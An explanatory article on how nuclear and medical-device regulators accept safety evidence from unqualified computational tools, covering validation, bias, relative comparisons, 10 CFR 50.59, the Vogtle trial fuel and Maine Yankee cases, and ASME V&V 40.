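# How regulators accept safety evidence from unqualified tools, and the role of relative comparisons

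## Qualified tools, unqualified tools and relative comparisons

Regulators of hazardous technologies rarely measure safety themselves. They decide whether to permit an activity mainly on evidence submitted by the applicant, who usually produces it with a tool such as a computer program, laboratory test or scoring procedure. A qualified tool is one that the regulator, or a process the regulator recognises, has accepted for a stated use. An unqualified tool has not been accepted for the use in question, even if it has been accepted for another. Regulators often receive evidence from unqualified tools, and some of it is a relative comparison, which is a claim about how far a change moves a risk away from a case the regulator already accepts. The fullest records of this practice come from nuclear power.

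Suppose the operator of a nuclear power station wants to use its pool to store a new fuel with slightly more fissile uranium than the old one. The operator models the pool with each fuel and finds that the new fuel brings it very slightly closer to a chain reaction. The regulator accepted an analysis of the old fuel years ago, but it has never approved the program used for the two new calculations. The operator argues that the difference between the two results could be accurate even if both results are wrong.

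The operator here is the licensee, the organisation that holds or seeks permission and must show that its activity is safe. In the United States, the regulator is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Southern Nuclear's *License Amendment Request and Exemptions to Allow Use of Lead Test Assemblies* (2022) is a real request similar to the invented one. It concerned four trial fuel assemblies for the Vogtle plant in Georgia. An assembly is a bundle of fuel rods. At Vogtle, each assembly has 264 rods and each reactor holds 193 assemblies. Four rods in each trial assembly could contain uranium enriched to 6% in uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction, which is above the NRC's 5% limit. This raises the assembly's average enrichment from 5% to about 5.015%.

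The trial rods also had a new kind of pellet and a new metal tube around it, and the company conceded that its licensed methods "do not fully accommodate" the design. It compensated with conservative assumptions and with judgements based on test results. For storage, it modelled the racks with the old fuel and with the new, and compared the results. The NRC granted the exemption in August 2023 (NRC, *Southern Nuclear Operating Company; Vogtle Electric Generating Plant, Units 1 and 2*, 2023), and the assemblies were in the reactor by April 2025 (Nuclear News, *Higher enriched nuclear fuel being tested at Vogtle*, 2025).

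### Why so much rests on calculation

A safety analysis is the documented argument that a facility will stay within its limits. NRC's *Design-Specific Review Standard for mPower iPWR Design*, a 2013 guide for staff reviewing a small reactor, restates the legal requirement that the analysis assess the risk to public health and safety and determine the margins of safety during normal operation and the transients expected during the plant's life.

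Many of the conditions that matter most for safety cannot be tested directly. An operator cannot break a main coolant pipe to see how hot the fuel gets, or fill a storage pool with misplaced fresh fuel to see whether a chain reaction starts. According to a draft standard from ISO, the international standards body, engineers can measure reactivity (how far a system is from a self-sustaining reaction) in mock-ups or working reactors. But instruments in a working plant usually lack the detail to test a program's individual models, so the NRC guide treats plant data mainly as confirmation. Experiments on smaller rigs need further analysis of what changes with scale. Safety arguments therefore rely on calculation to extend results from tested conditions to the ones that concern the regulator.

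The tool in such an analysis is what the NRC guide calls an "evaluation model", which includes the programs, the assumptions, the parameter values and the procedure for handling inputs and outputs. Two analysts who use the same software but different input procedures are therefore using different tools for regulatory purposes.

### K-effective and the storage limit

The key quantity in fuel storage is the effective multiplication factor, or k-effective, which is the ratio of the number of neutrons in one generation of fissions to the number in the generation before. At 1.0 the chain reaction sustains itself, and engineers call the system critical. The reaction dies away below 1.0 and grows above it. At 0.95, for example, every 100 neutrons give rise to 95 in the next generation and about 90 in the one after.

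*Guidance for Performing Criticality Analyses of Fuel Storage at Light-Water Reactor Power Plants* (2019), from the American nuclear industry's trade body, the Nuclear Energy Institute, sets out the federal limits. These limits depend on what surrounds the fuel, because water slows neutrons, which makes fission more likely, while boron dissolved in the water absorbs neutrons.

| Storage condition | Limit on k-effective |
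|---|---|
| New-fuel racks, flooded with unborated water | 0.95 |
| New-fuel racks, in mist or foam of the most reactive density | 0.98 |
| Pool whose analysis takes no credit for boron, unborated water | 0.95 |
| Pool whose analysis takes credit for boron, unborated water | below 1.0 |
| The same pool, borated water | 0.95 |

The licensee has to meet each limit at a 95% probability and a 95% confidence level, so a best estimate just under 0.95 is not enough. For one accident, a block of misplaced trial assemblies in borated water, Southern Nuclear reported a k-effective of 0.9469, including 0.045 for bias and uncertainty. This was 0.0031 below the limit.

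### Verification, validation, bias and margin

Verification means checking that a tool does what its specification requires. For example, an analyst solves a simple problem exactly by hand and confirms that the program returns the same answer. Validation means checking the tool's output against reality for a stated use. For example, an analyst models a laboratory experiment in which real fuel reached a k-effective of exactly 1.0 and compares the program's result with that value. Bias is the systematic part of a tool's error, which repetition does not remove. A program that keeps returning about 0.995 for such experiments has a bias of −0.005. The safety margin is the difference between the calculated value and the limit it must not pass, so a result of 0.93 against a limit of 0.95 leaves a margin of 0.02.

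Bias is easy to overlook because the random part of the error is much more visible in the output. Most programs that calculate k-effective simulate large numbers of neutrons by repeated random sampling, so the answer varies a little from run to run, and more computing time reduces this scatter. In Southern Nuclear's calculations for its new-fuel racks, the scatter was at most 0.00007. The allowance of 0.045 in the accident case is more than 600 times as large, so a result that is stable to four decimal places can still be wrong in the second.

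Agreement between two programs doesn't show that either is accurate, since both may share an error. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation for Studsvik Topical Report SSP-14-P01/028-TR-S1* reviews a reactor-physics package called CMS5. Part of the package matched a more detailed program well, but NRC staff said that both could still be biased relative to real-world data.

How much this matters depends on the margin. The NRC's mPower guide requires the combined uncertainty of the program and its application to be smaller than the design margin. The Nuclear Energy Institute says that an applicant whose result is far below the limit may make more assumptions than one whose result is close to it.

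### Accepted for what, in which version, in whose hands

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), the expert body that advises the NRC, addressed programs that simulate the flow of water and steam in its letter *Issues Associated With Industry-Developed Thermal-Hydraulic Codes* (2001). It wrote that such a code "cannot be approved a priori for all applications". The NRC staff must first be satisfied, the committee said, that the data on which the code has been shown to work cover the range the application needs.

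The same tool can be qualified for one range of fuel enrichment and unqualified for another, as CMS5 shows. The NRC had approved the package for enrichments up to 5%. In January 2025 its developer, Studsvik Scandpower, asked for an extension to 10% without changing the method. The NRC staff compared the package's errors on different sets of laboratory experiments, using a statistical test for whether two averages differ. Below 8% enrichment, the biases looked comparable with those the staff had accepted before, but above 8% the difference was statistically significant. The staff acknowledged that poorly documented experiments might explain the difference, but without more data they could not conclude that the package's standard allowances for error still held. They therefore accepted CMS5 up to 8%. Between 8% and 10%, each plant has to justify the allowances and get the NRC's approval for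 its own application.

Acceptance can also be limited to certain types of accident. TRACG, a simulation program for boiling-water reactors, is approved for a broad set of transients and accidents, including loss of coolant, but the NRC still reviewed it again for accidents in which a control rod drops out of the core.

One reason for this caution is that an error can be harmless for one question and serious for another. According to the ACRS letter, Novak Zuber, then on the staff of the Atomic Energy Commission, reviewed RELAP4 in 1974 and concluded that its momentum equation was wrong. Several later codes drew on the family of programs to which RELAP4 belonged. Nobody corrected the equation at the time, because the effect on peak fuel-cladding temperature after a large pipe break seemed small. The committee complained that people went on to use the codes for more and more purposes without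 a good understanding of what such decisions implied. The letter also describes the analysis of an experiment on boiling in the core, in which the program could reproduce the swelling of the boiling water only if the analysts changed a friction term by a factor of five. That mattered less than one might expect for the peak temperature, but could matter a great deal if the safety question was whether the water still covered the core.

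The program's version and its user also matter. Under the NRC guide, every check should use the frozen version that the applicant submitted, since even "small" changes can alter results that nobody expected them to affect. When a program offers a choice of formulas without clear guidance, two competent people can get different answers to the same problem, which the ACRS calls a "user effect". The Nuclear Energy Institute therefore asks the organisation doing the analysis to do its own validation of the program against experiments, reasoning that this qualifies the analysts and their computers as well as the software.

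### Absolute and relative claims

An absolute claim places a quantity below a fixed limit. For fuel storage it has the form

k(calculated) + allowance for bias and uncertainty ≤ 0.95.

An absolute safety claim needs a tool whose bias has been measured under conditions like those of the application, and an allowance large enough to cover any remaining uncertainty. An unqualified tool is weak here because nobody with authority has agreed what its allowance should be.

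A relative claim limits a difference:

k(new case) − k(baseline) ≤ permitted change.

The baseline is the accepted case from which the analyst measures a change. If an earlier, approved analysis put the old fuel at 0.940 with all allowances included, and the new fuel adds 0.003, the pool should be at 0.943. This argument is attractive because the tool's own bias does not appear in the formula, but it depends on other conditions. The baseline has to be sound and still describe the plant as it is. The analyst has to run both cases with the same tool and settings, and the tool has to err by nearly the same amount in each. The baseline's margin has to be large enough to cover the new change and any earlier changes that have already used part of it.

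In Vogtle's storage calculations, the gap between the reference fuel and the trial assemblies was unusually large. The reference fuel gave 0.9455 in one pool arrangement and the trial assemblies 0.7970. In the flooded new-fuel rack, the figures were 0.9219 and 0.8037. The trial fuel's results were lower despite its extra uranium because the model included the effect of neutron-absorbing coatings on 128 of its rods. Southern Nuclear argued that the biases and uncertainties for the trial fuel should be of the same order as those for the licensed fuel, and that such a large gap made a detailed analysis of them unnecessary. This seems reasonable, since the program's error would have had to differ by more than 0.11 between two broadly similar bundles of uranium rods to overturn the comparison in the flooded rack. The same argument would be much weaker for the invented operator at the start, whose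 case depends entirely on a very small difference.

For a dry rack, however, the company calculated that k-effective would rise from 0.7539 to 0.8276 under the worst-case assumption that every rod held 6% fuel and none had an absorbing coating. A relative claim of "no higher than before" would have failed there, although both figures are well below 0.95. A change can also pass a relative test but exceed the absolute limit if the baseline was already too high, so a regulator who cares about the limit will want to know the baseline as well as the size of the change. The NRC made an absolute finding on the Vogtle fuel, concluding with reasonable assurance that the assemblies would meet the storage limits if there were controls on where they could go.

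In *Nonconservatism in Pressurized Water Reactor Spent Fuel Storage Pool Reactivity Equivalencing Calculations* (2001), the NRC warned licensees that judging stored fuel by its equivalence to a reference fuel could understate the risk.

### Why unqualified tools reach regulators

The plainest reason is time and money. Eleven months after Studsvik submitted its request, NRC staff were still discussing with the company what limit to put on the approval. Fuel requests are no quicker. Vogtle's took 13 months, and NRC's *Licensing Actions for Accident Tolerant Fuels* shows a similar interval for trial assemblies at the Calvert Cliffs plant, from December 2019 to January 2021. A licensee that had to qualify a new tool first could face both waits in succession. The burden may also discourage improvement. The ACRS said 25 years ago that the industry had been reluctant to update its codes even where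 that was desirable, "perhaps" because of regulatory review and the cost of licensing changes. If the committee's guess is right, the approved tool in some disputes will be the older and less accurate one.

New materials and operating conditions also fall outside the range for which tools have been approved. To support CMS5 at higher enrichments, Studsvik relied on five critical experiments, four of them from the Kurchatov Institute in the Soviet Union in the 1960s, and gaps in their documentation became one of the main difficulties of the review. Southern Nuclear's request for Vogtle was partly circular, since one of its reasons for loading the trial rods was that they would supply data to validate and update the analysis methods. A regulator has to permit the first use of a new fuel before there is enough evidence to fully qualify the tools for analysing it, and a small trial with wide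 margins is a sensible place to start.

Other fields have no process for approving tools. Under the NRC's procedure for reactor codes, the developer submits a theory manual, a user manual, an assessment against experiments and a quality-assurance plan, and the NRC issues a decision with stated limits. Evaluations of AI models have no established equivalent. Developers and outside institutes write, revise and retire the tests, and no regulator accepts a given version for a given safety question. A developer that offers a benchmark score as safety evidence is therefore using an unqualified tool, however carefully the benchmark was built.

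## Finding out whether the rules require an approved method

A licensee should find out whether an unapproved tool needs approval before arguing about how good it is. For an operating reactor in the United States, the answer usually starts with 10 CFR 50.59, the federal regulation under which a licensee may make changes without first asking the NRC. The regulation covers calculations as well as equipment such as pumps and valves. In *Changes, Tests, and Experiments* (1999), the rule that gave the regulation its present form, the NRC explained that it had written the definitions so that licensees would also evaluate changes to the analyses behind the plant.

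The reference point is the final safety analysis report, in which the licensee describes the plant and the analyses that show it is safe. The licensee keeps this report up to date, and 10 CFR 50.59 applies to the updated version.

The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Guidelines for 10 CFR 50.59 Evaluations* (2000), the final draft of an industry handbook on the rule, sets out the steps for assessing a change. The licensee first uses ordinary engineering to satisfy itself that the change is safe. It then checks whether a more specific regulation governs the change, whether the change alters the technical specifications (operating limits that form part of the licence), and whether the change is too minor to need a full evaluation. If these checks don't settle whether the change needs a licence amendment, the licensee applies eight criteria, and a change that meets any one of them needs an amendment.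 Most of the criteria concern the plant, such as a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident. The eighth concerns the tool and is met if the change would result in "a departure from a method of evaluation" described in the safety analysis report.

The Institute describes the rule as a threshold for regulatory review, "not the final determination of safety". The NRC made the same point in 1999 when it dropped the term "unreviewed safety question", which had led people to confuse the need for approval with a finding about safety. So a plant may need approval to use an excellent tool but not to use a mediocre one that its safety analysis report already describes.

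Sometimes another regulation prevents a licensee from relying on 10 CFR 50.59, whatever tool it uses. Southern Nuclear's trial fuel at Vogtle exceeded the 5% enrichment limit, so the company needed an exemption from a regulation, which licensees cannot grant themselves under 10 CFR 50.59.

### Changing part of a method

The NRC's *Guidance for Implementation of 10 CFR 50.59, "Changes, Tests, and Experiments"* (2016), a draft guide, reproduces the legal definition of a departure. Under this definition, a licensee may change an element of the method in its safety analysis report if the results are "conservative or essentially the same". It may switch to another method only if the NRC has approved it "for the intended application".

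The table applies this definition to some invented cases. In each, the licensee calculates the peak temperature of the fuel's metal cladding after a pipe break. The federal limit is 2,200°F, and the method in the safety analysis report gives 2,000°F.

| Change to the method | New result | Can the licensee proceed without approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Same program on a new computer | 1,998°F, within the margin of error | Yes |
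| One formula replaced | 2,050°F | Yes |
| One formula replaced | 1,900°F | No |
| Different program, approved for this analysis at this type of plant | 1,900°F | Yes, if it meets the conditions of the approval |
| Different program, not approved | 2,000°F | No |

In the two cases with a replaced formula, the licensee needs approval for the formula that makes the plant appear safer but not for the one that makes it appear less safe, which may seem backwards. "Conservative" here means that the new result is closer to the limit, leaving the licensee less margin. A result of 1,900°F adds 100 degrees of calculated margin without any change to the plant, and the licensee could later use that margin to justify running the reactor at higher power. In *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, a rule proposed in July 2026, the NRC says it chose the 1999 wording to keep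 oversight of the margins and conservative assumptions on which it had based its licensing decisions. It meant to allow "only a small degree of flexibility" when results moved in the non-conservative direction. The new formula may well be more accurate, but the licensee has to show that to the NRC in an amendment request.

The words "essentially the same" allow a small degree of flexibility, and the standard example came from the NRC's own staff. In November 1999 they objected to draft industry guidance that listed kinds of departure that would count as "essentially the same". They wrote that the test applies to a method's results, not to the departure itself. They suggested a better example, in which a licensee moves a method from a mainframe to a workstation, runs cases on both machines, and finds that the results always differ by less than 1%. That is less than the margin of error for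 this type of calculation, so the results are essentially the same. Pietrangelo (1999), the Nuclear Energy Institute's director of licensing, replied the following month that the Institute would add the example to its guidance.

Even under this example, a licensee that moves its program to a new computer still has to run the cases and examine the differences. Whether a 1% difference is acceptable depends on the margin of error for the type of analysis. In fuel storage, 1% of a k-effective of 0.9469 is about 0.0095, three times the distance between Southern Nuclear's worst accident case and its limit.

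The meaning of "margin of error" is open to some argument. A licensee could claim that it covers the whole allowance for bias and uncertainty in an analysis, which was 0.045 at Vogtle, in which case almost any revision would pass. The Institute's revised wording suggests a narrower reading. Pietrangelo described variation from "routine analysis sensitivities or calculational differences", giving rounding errors and different computers as examples. These are small numerical effects that appear when an analyst repeats a calculation, and they have little to do with whether the physics in the program is right.

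A vague description of a method in the safety analysis report does not give the licensee more freedom to change that method. An early draft of the industry guidance would have let licensees skip the evaluation if a change did not alter the report's description of the method. The NRC staff rejected this because such descriptions are generally incomplete. Under the compromise, the rule covers a computer program even if the report only names it. The licensee may change the program without a full evaluation only if it stays within the limits in the NRC's approval of the method and in the technical report that the NRC reviewed.

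### Replacing the method

When a licensee replaces the whole method, the test becomes whether the NRC has approved the new method for that purpose, instead of whether the results are close. Approval can depend on the details of the use, as with CMS5 and its 8% enrichment limit.

It is harder to decide whether an approval at one plant also applies at another. The NRC met with the Nuclear Energy Institute to look for guidelines that would let licensees decide this themselves. In comments on the draft guidance, NRC staff wanted the licensee to have a programme for showing its competence with the method. They also wanted more guidance on how a licensee would determine that the method was technically appropriate for the new use and within the bounds of what the NRC had accepted.

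The NRC endorsed the finished handbook in November 2000, but one sentence in it blurred the line between revising a method and replacing it. Under that sentence, a licensee was not departing from its method if it used a "methodology revision" whose results were essentially the same as, or more conservative than, those from either "the previous revision of the same methodology" or a different method that the NRC had already accepted. Years later, after reviewing licensees' evaluations under the rule, NRC staff concluded that the sentence could mislead people.

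One problem was that the sentence combined two legal tests. Closeness of results matters when a licensee changes an element of its own method, but only approval for the intended application counts when it changes to another method. A loose reading of the handbook could have allowed an unapproved program because its results matched those of an approved one. The distinction matters because two programs can agree on the cases an analyst compares and differ on others.

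The other problem was the baseline. NRC staff wrote that any comparison must be with the method currently described in the safety analysis report, which might not be "the previous revision." Suppose a developer revises a program ten times, and each revision lowers the calculated cladding temperature by 5°F. A licensee that compares each revision with the one before sees ten negligible changes, even though the tenth gives a temperature 50°F lower than the original method in its safety analysis report. This requirement does not completely prevent such drift, because the licensee updates the report as it makes changes, so the reference method can change too.

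The NRC (2019) issued Revision 1 of Regulatory Guide 1.187 in May 2019. The guide still endorsed the industry handbook, but now "with clarifications". The NRC had first endorsed the handbook more than 18 years earlier.

### Comparing the plant before and after a change

So far the comparisons have been between two methods applied to the same plant. A licensee also has to compare the plant before and after a change, to see whether the change meets any of the other criteria. This is the kind of relative comparison introduced with the fuel pool. The NRC staff took a position on it in a 1997 policy paper, SECY-97-035, which the agency summarises in its 2026 proposal.

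The staff acknowledged that new methods would predict plant behaviour more accurately, but found that comparing results from two different methods was not valid for a decision under 10 CFR 50.59. A licensee that wants to use a new method has to use it to analyse the plant both before and after the change. The method must also be valid, for example because the NRC has already approved it.

Using one method throughout keeps a difference between methods from being mistaken for an effect of the modification. Suppose the old method gives 2,000°F for the existing plant, the new method gives results 50 degrees lower for any plant, and a modification adds 30 degrees. If the licensee compares the old method's result for the existing plant with the new method's result for the modified plant, it gets 2,000°F and 1,980°F, and the modification appears to have made the plant cooler. If it uses the new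 method for both, it gets 1,950°F and 1,980°F, which shows the 30-degree increase.

The new method's error cancels in this example only because it is the same 50 degrees in both cases, and an analyst cannot learn that by running the method twice. In 1997 the NRC staff required the method to be valid as well as consistent. So when a licensee makes a decision alone, using an unqualified tool only to calculate a difference is not enough to make the tool acceptable.

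That position governs what a licensee may decide without the NRC, but it does not prevent the NRC from considering such evidence when the licensee asks for permission.

### Ways to get a tool accepted

Generic approval is the most useful outcome for a developer that expects many customers. The developer describes the method in a topical report, a document on a single subject that many licensees can cite, and the NRC staff issue a safety evaluation with whatever limits they think necessary. A licensee can adopt the method under 10 CFR 50.59 if its use stays within those limits. The drawback, as with CMS5, is a long review with an uncertain outcome.

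A second NRC process covers the competence of the analysts. Licensees that wanted to take over analyses from their fuel suppliers had to show the NRC that they were competent to do them. In 1999, the NRC simplified this process in Generic Letter 83-11, Supplement 1. The licensee sets up a programme with written procedures for applying the approved methods, staff training, quality assurance, and control of changes. It also compares its own calculations with suitable benchmarks, such as plant measurements or results from an established analysis. It then notifies the NRC that it has done this, and does not have to submit a topical report of its own. This helps a licensee only if the NRC has already approved the method, which is why the NRC staff wanted the handbook to link the letter with the phrase "intended application".

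American nuclear rules require strict quality assurance for items that perform safety functions, and many software companies do not work under such a system. Through commercial-grade dedication, a licensee or supplier can still use their products if it identifies the characteristics that matter for the safety function and verifies them through tests, inspections, surveys of the software company or the product's performance record. For an analysis program, this could include checking that a particular version solves a set of problems correctly and that the software company controls changes to the code. Dedication gives assurance about the software's quality, but it does not make the calculation an approved method under 10 CFR 50.59, so a dedicated program may still need the NRC's approval before it can replace the one in the safety analysis report.

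The remaining option is to have the staff judge the unapproved tool as part of a single licence request. This suits a relative comparison because the staff can consider the size of the difference, the margin to the limit and any restrictions on the plant together. They can accept a calculation for one decision without endorsing the tool for any other.

It is hard to find a clear precedent in which the NRC staff accepted an unapproved code expressly because the licensee used only a difference between its results. Vogtle comes close, but there the NRC also considered the conservative modelling and the fact that only four assemblies were involved, and its finding was absolute. The case supports using a comparison as part of an argument, but not relying on the comparison alone.

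### Maine Yankee and approval with conditions

Using an approved code does not guarantee that the analysis is acceptable. In December 1995 the NRC received an anonymous allegation that Yankee Atomic Electric Company, which did safety analyses for the Maine Yankee pressurised-water reactor, had knowingly carried out inadequate calculations of emergency core cooling to support increases in the reactor's power.

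The company had analyzed small breaks in the cooling system using RELAP5YA, its own version of a widely used accident code. The NRC had approved RELAP5YA in 1989, subject to conditions. NRC staff concluded that the Maine Yankee analysis had not met those conditions and did not comply with the federal requirements for emergency cooling calculations.

In January 1996 the NRC ordered the plant to run at no more than 2,440 megawatts of thermal power, the level in its original licence. That was about 90% of the 2,700 megawatts that later amendments had allowed. A wider inspection that year found more problems. Maine Yankee never returned to full power, and in 1997 its owners decided to close it permanently, mainly for economic reasons.

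A conditional approval covers only the uses that meet its conditions, so a licensee that ignores them is in much the same position as one with an unapproved tool. This is very hard to see from outside, because the safety analysis names an approved code and its result lies below the limit. A reader has to check the analysis against each condition of the approval to find the failure. At Maine Yankee, nobody made that check until an allegation prompted it, several years after the approval. The submission should therefore list the method's conditions, with evidence that the analysis meets each one.

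The NRC's response is also informative. It did not try to estimate how wrong the calculations were and reduce the power by a corresponding amount. It returned the plant to its original power level, in effect withdrawing the increases that depended on the disputed work. (A separate rule requires licensees to report errors in emergency-cooling models and their estimated effect on the results.)

### The 2026 proposal to approve the process

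The July 2026 proposal would change the eighth criterion. It resulted from President Trump's May 2025 order that the NRC carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations, and it runs to several hundred pages on topics from construction permits to emergency planning. The NRC invited comments for 45 days after publication, so the details could change before a final rule.

Under the proposed text, a licensee could depart from the method in its safety analysis report without an amendment if it had shown the new method to be credible through a programme of verification, validation and uncertainty quantification. Uncertainty quantification means estimating how far the result could be wrong and why. A new section, 10 CFR 50.221, would contain the requirements for these voluntary programmes. The existing definition of a departure would remain, so a licensee could still rely on results that are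 "conservative or essentially the same" or on a method that the NRC has approved.

The programme would have to specify which activities a model needs and how the licensee judges whether the results are good enough. Besides verification and validation, these activities could include sensitivity analyses, studies of how small experiments scale up to a full plant, and comparisons with operating data. The licensee would have to identify the model's limits and key assumptions, and could not rely on the model until the work was complete.

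The amount of scrutiny would depend on the model's risk, which the NRC defines as the likelihood that the model will mislead combined with the consequences if it does. For a low-risk model, the licensee's own quality-assurance procedures could confirm that the work was adequate. For a medium-risk model, the confirmation "may be provided by an external organization" independent of the modellers. High-risk models would still need NRC review and approval, generally through a licence amendment or a topical report.

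The NRC says that a single generic process would not be appropriate, because the physics, numerical techniques and uncertainties vary too much between methods and reactors. It would have to approve a process tailored to each evaluation method and each intended application. After that approval, the licensee would have more freedom to revise or replace the method within the approved process.

The NRC's main argument is that the present rule discourages improvement. Many plants still have the methods from their original safety analysis reports, and a licensee needs an amendment to use a more realistic program. The amendment takes time for both the licensee and the NRC, so some licensees may decide not to seek one. The ACRS suspected something similar in 2001. There is also an old complaint of this kind about 10 CFR 50.59 as a whole. Before the 1999 revision took effect, the Nuclear Energy Institute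 reported that licensees had withdrawn some beneficial changes when they learned they would need an amendment.

The agency adds that computing power has grown enormously since the 1990s and that other regulators are moving from reviewing individual models to reviewing how organisations establish that their models are credible. Its main example is guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration issued in November 2023. The agency expects the change to be particularly useful for new reactor designs, which often lack large experimental databases at the time of a first licence application. Their operators could update the methods as data came in, without a full NRC review each time.

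These are reasonable arguments, but the proposal gives up the 1999 rule's protection of the conservatism built into specific methods. The NRC writes that an approved programme would create a new licensing basis focused on how a licensee selects and applies its methods "rather than the characteristics of the specific method and the inherent conservatisms". Old methods are often crude in ways that err on the side of caution, and that caution covers undiscovered errors as well as known ones. A more realistic method removes some of it. If the licensee then uses the extra calculated margin for a change to the plant, the safety of the change depends on whether the uncertainty estimate was right.

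This problem is most severe for new reactors. A shortage of data makes it burdensome to demonstrate a mature method, as the NRC says, but it also weakens validation, and a careful process cannot make up for missing measurements. The best argument for the proposal in this case is that operating the reactors will eventually produce those measurements, which suggests that licensees should have less freedom at first and more later.

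Much would also depend on who assigns the risk level. A licensee has an interest in describing a model as low-risk, because its own staff could then confirm the work. The NRC would see the classification scheme when it approved the programme, but not necessarily each classification. The Maine Yankee case is a reason for concern. The approval there set conditions on a particular code, which an inspector could compare with a particular calculation. Conditions on a process are likely to involve more judgement, and violations would be harder to prove.

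The proposal might not save the industry much. The accident calculations that take longest to review may count as high-risk, and these would still go to the NRC. A licensee that expects to change a method only once might find it as easy to request an amendment as to get a tailored programme approved.

The definition of credibility matters for relative comparisons because it concerns how far people can justifiably trust a model's predictions "for a specific purpose", and calculating a difference could be such a purpose. A licensee could plausibly propose a programme for a method that it would use only to compare two fuel designs, and validate how well the method predicts the difference between them. The licensee would still have to persuade the NRC to trust the method, but earlier, when it sought approval for the programme.

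The same package would make the role of relative claims in 10 CFR 50.59 more explicit. A licensee could use calculated changes in risk to show that a modification causes no "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of equipment malfunctions. The usual measures would be the estimated frequencies of core damage and of a large early release of radioactive material. The licensee would also have to preserve safety margins and defence in depth, meaning several independent layers of protection. But the risk model would have to cover the proposed change fully, and the NRC must already have found the model acceptable in an earlier approved application.

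## Deciding how much proof the tool needs

A licensee that has to defend an unapproved tool needs to know how much evidence will be enough. Full validation for every use would cost too much, while a light check could miss a serious error. The NRC's proposed 10 CFR 50.221 would set the amount of validation according to the risk that a model misleads people, and medical regulators already do something similar. The NRC's main example is FDA's guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), which builds on V&V 40, a verification and validation standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published in 2018.

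### The ASME V&V 40 method

The manufacturer first states a question of interest, which is the specific question that the tool will help to answer (Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2021, *In silico trials*). "Is the device safe?" is too broad, and a better example, from Pathmanathan's (2024) slides for a webinar on the FDA guidance, is whether a device resists fatigue fracture under the worst expected radial load.

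The manufacturer then defines the context of use, which covers what the tool's output and other evidence will each contribute to the answer. These contributions can differ between questions about the same product. According to *Fluid-structure interaction simulation of mechanical aortic valves*, a review of heart-valve modelling, simulation may fully replace physical tests of a valve's flow performance, but engineers would combine it with experiments to assess clotting and blood damage.

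Model risk combines two ratings, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is the weight of the tool's output relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is the harm a wrong answer could cause. The manufacturer rates this harm as if the simulation did not exist, because a fractured implant injures the patient whatever evidence led to the mistake. Model risk depends on how the tool is used, so the same program can be low-risk in one submission and high-risk in another.

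The standard lists many credibility factors and describes several grades of rigour for each. The model risk sets the target grade for each factor. For the number of physical samples in a validation test, the grades are a single sample, several samples, and enough samples to be statistically relevant. A medium risk could justify the middle grade.

Some factors concern verification or validation. Others concern applicability, meaning how closely the validation tests resemble the intended use. Viceconti and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how bone changes around a hip implant. Engineers may validate it by measuring strain in synthetic bone in a laboratory, but it is meant to cover the range of bones and loads found in real patients. Good agreement in the laboratory would therefore be only limited evidence that the model is accurate for those patients.

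### One simulation in two roles

Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, applied the standard to one simulation with two contexts of use. The plates are titanium strips that surgeons use to hold broken ribs together. In the standard bending test, a plate rests on two rollers while two more press down on it. Park and Lee simulated this test for a flat plate with eight holes and compared the results with measurements on four real plates. They then used the simulation for two design changes.

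| | Supporting evidence | Sole evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Design change | Plates curved in advance to fit the rib | Plates with 10 or 12 holes |
| Physical tests of the new design | Ten plates | None |
| Model influence | Medium | High |
| Decision consequence | Medium | Medium |
| Permitted error | Below 10% | Below 5%, with uncertainty included in the comparison |

For the curved plates, the simulation differed from the measurements by up to about 7%. That was good enough for supporting evidence, because the decision would depend mainly on the physical tests, but it would have exceeded the limit if the simulation had been the only evidence.

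The longer plates had no measurements of their own, so the case for them depended on the flat eight-hole plate. The model's errors for that plate were about 2% for stiffness, 3% for the force at which the plate starts to bend permanently, and 5% for the force at 10 millimetres of bending. All were within the 5% limit, but the last was close to it. That error was also more than twice as large as the estimated uncertainty could explain, and Park and Lee had left numerical error out of the estimate. They accepted the model's overall performance, but even under the stricter grade they wrote that physical tests of the longer plates "would be required" before the simulation could serve as the only evidence.

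The study probably understates how much work a smaller role can save. Park and Lee ran the stricter checks for both uses, though they note that the supporting role alone would not have needed the uncertainty analysis. They also rated the simulation's influence in that role as medium, and a simulation used only to choose which plates to test would have less influence and need less proof.

The claim about the longer plates is a relative comparison. The simulation predicted that extra holes would change the plate's performance by less than 0.2%, but Park and Lee validated the simulation only to within 5% of measured values. A 5% limit on the error in each result does not show that the simulation can detect a 0.2% difference between two results. The better argument for the prediction is that the test standard keeps the rollers the same distance apart however long the plate is, so the section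 under load hardly changes.

Fixed limits such as 5% and 10% also don't account for how close the prediction is to the point where the decision would change. *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques*, a 2017 paper on simulating blood flow, suggests comparing the model's error with the gap between the predicted stress on the blood and the stress that damages red blood cells. A 20% error could change the decision if the predicted stress is nine-tenths of the damaging level, but not if it is one-tenth. Nuclear regulators apply the same reasoning to safety margins.

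### How the FDA took up the method

The 2023 guidance covers simulations based on physics or other known mechanisms, but excludes stand-alone machine learning. V&V 40 assumes manufacturers will validate their models with controlled laboratory tests, which are often impractical for a device inside a patient. The FDA therefore widened the range of evidence to eight categories, including animal and clinical data. It recommends that every submission show that the code works, how large the numerical error is, and how well the model reproduces real behaviour. Manufacturers can discuss their plans with the agency before starting.

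The guidance does not specify how much credibility a particular kind of submission needs. In the webinar (FDA transcript, 2024), an agency scientist said that V&V 40 does not prescribe a number for the final credibility either, and that "it's often a justification". A participant asked whether a manufacturer could get a device in the highest risk class approved on computer models alone. An FDA reviewer replied that this was possible in theory but "a hard road to travel", and suggested combining simulated and real clinical data.

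FDA's draft guidance on drugs, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), covers machine learning separately. It takes the question of interest, context of use and model risk from V&V 40 and illustrates them with two hypothetical drugs.

Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so participants in earlier trials spent 24 hours in hospital after each dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants, who would go home. The overall risk is high because both the model's influence and the consequence of an error are high. The company would decide who goes home using only the model's output, and someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction without proper treatment.

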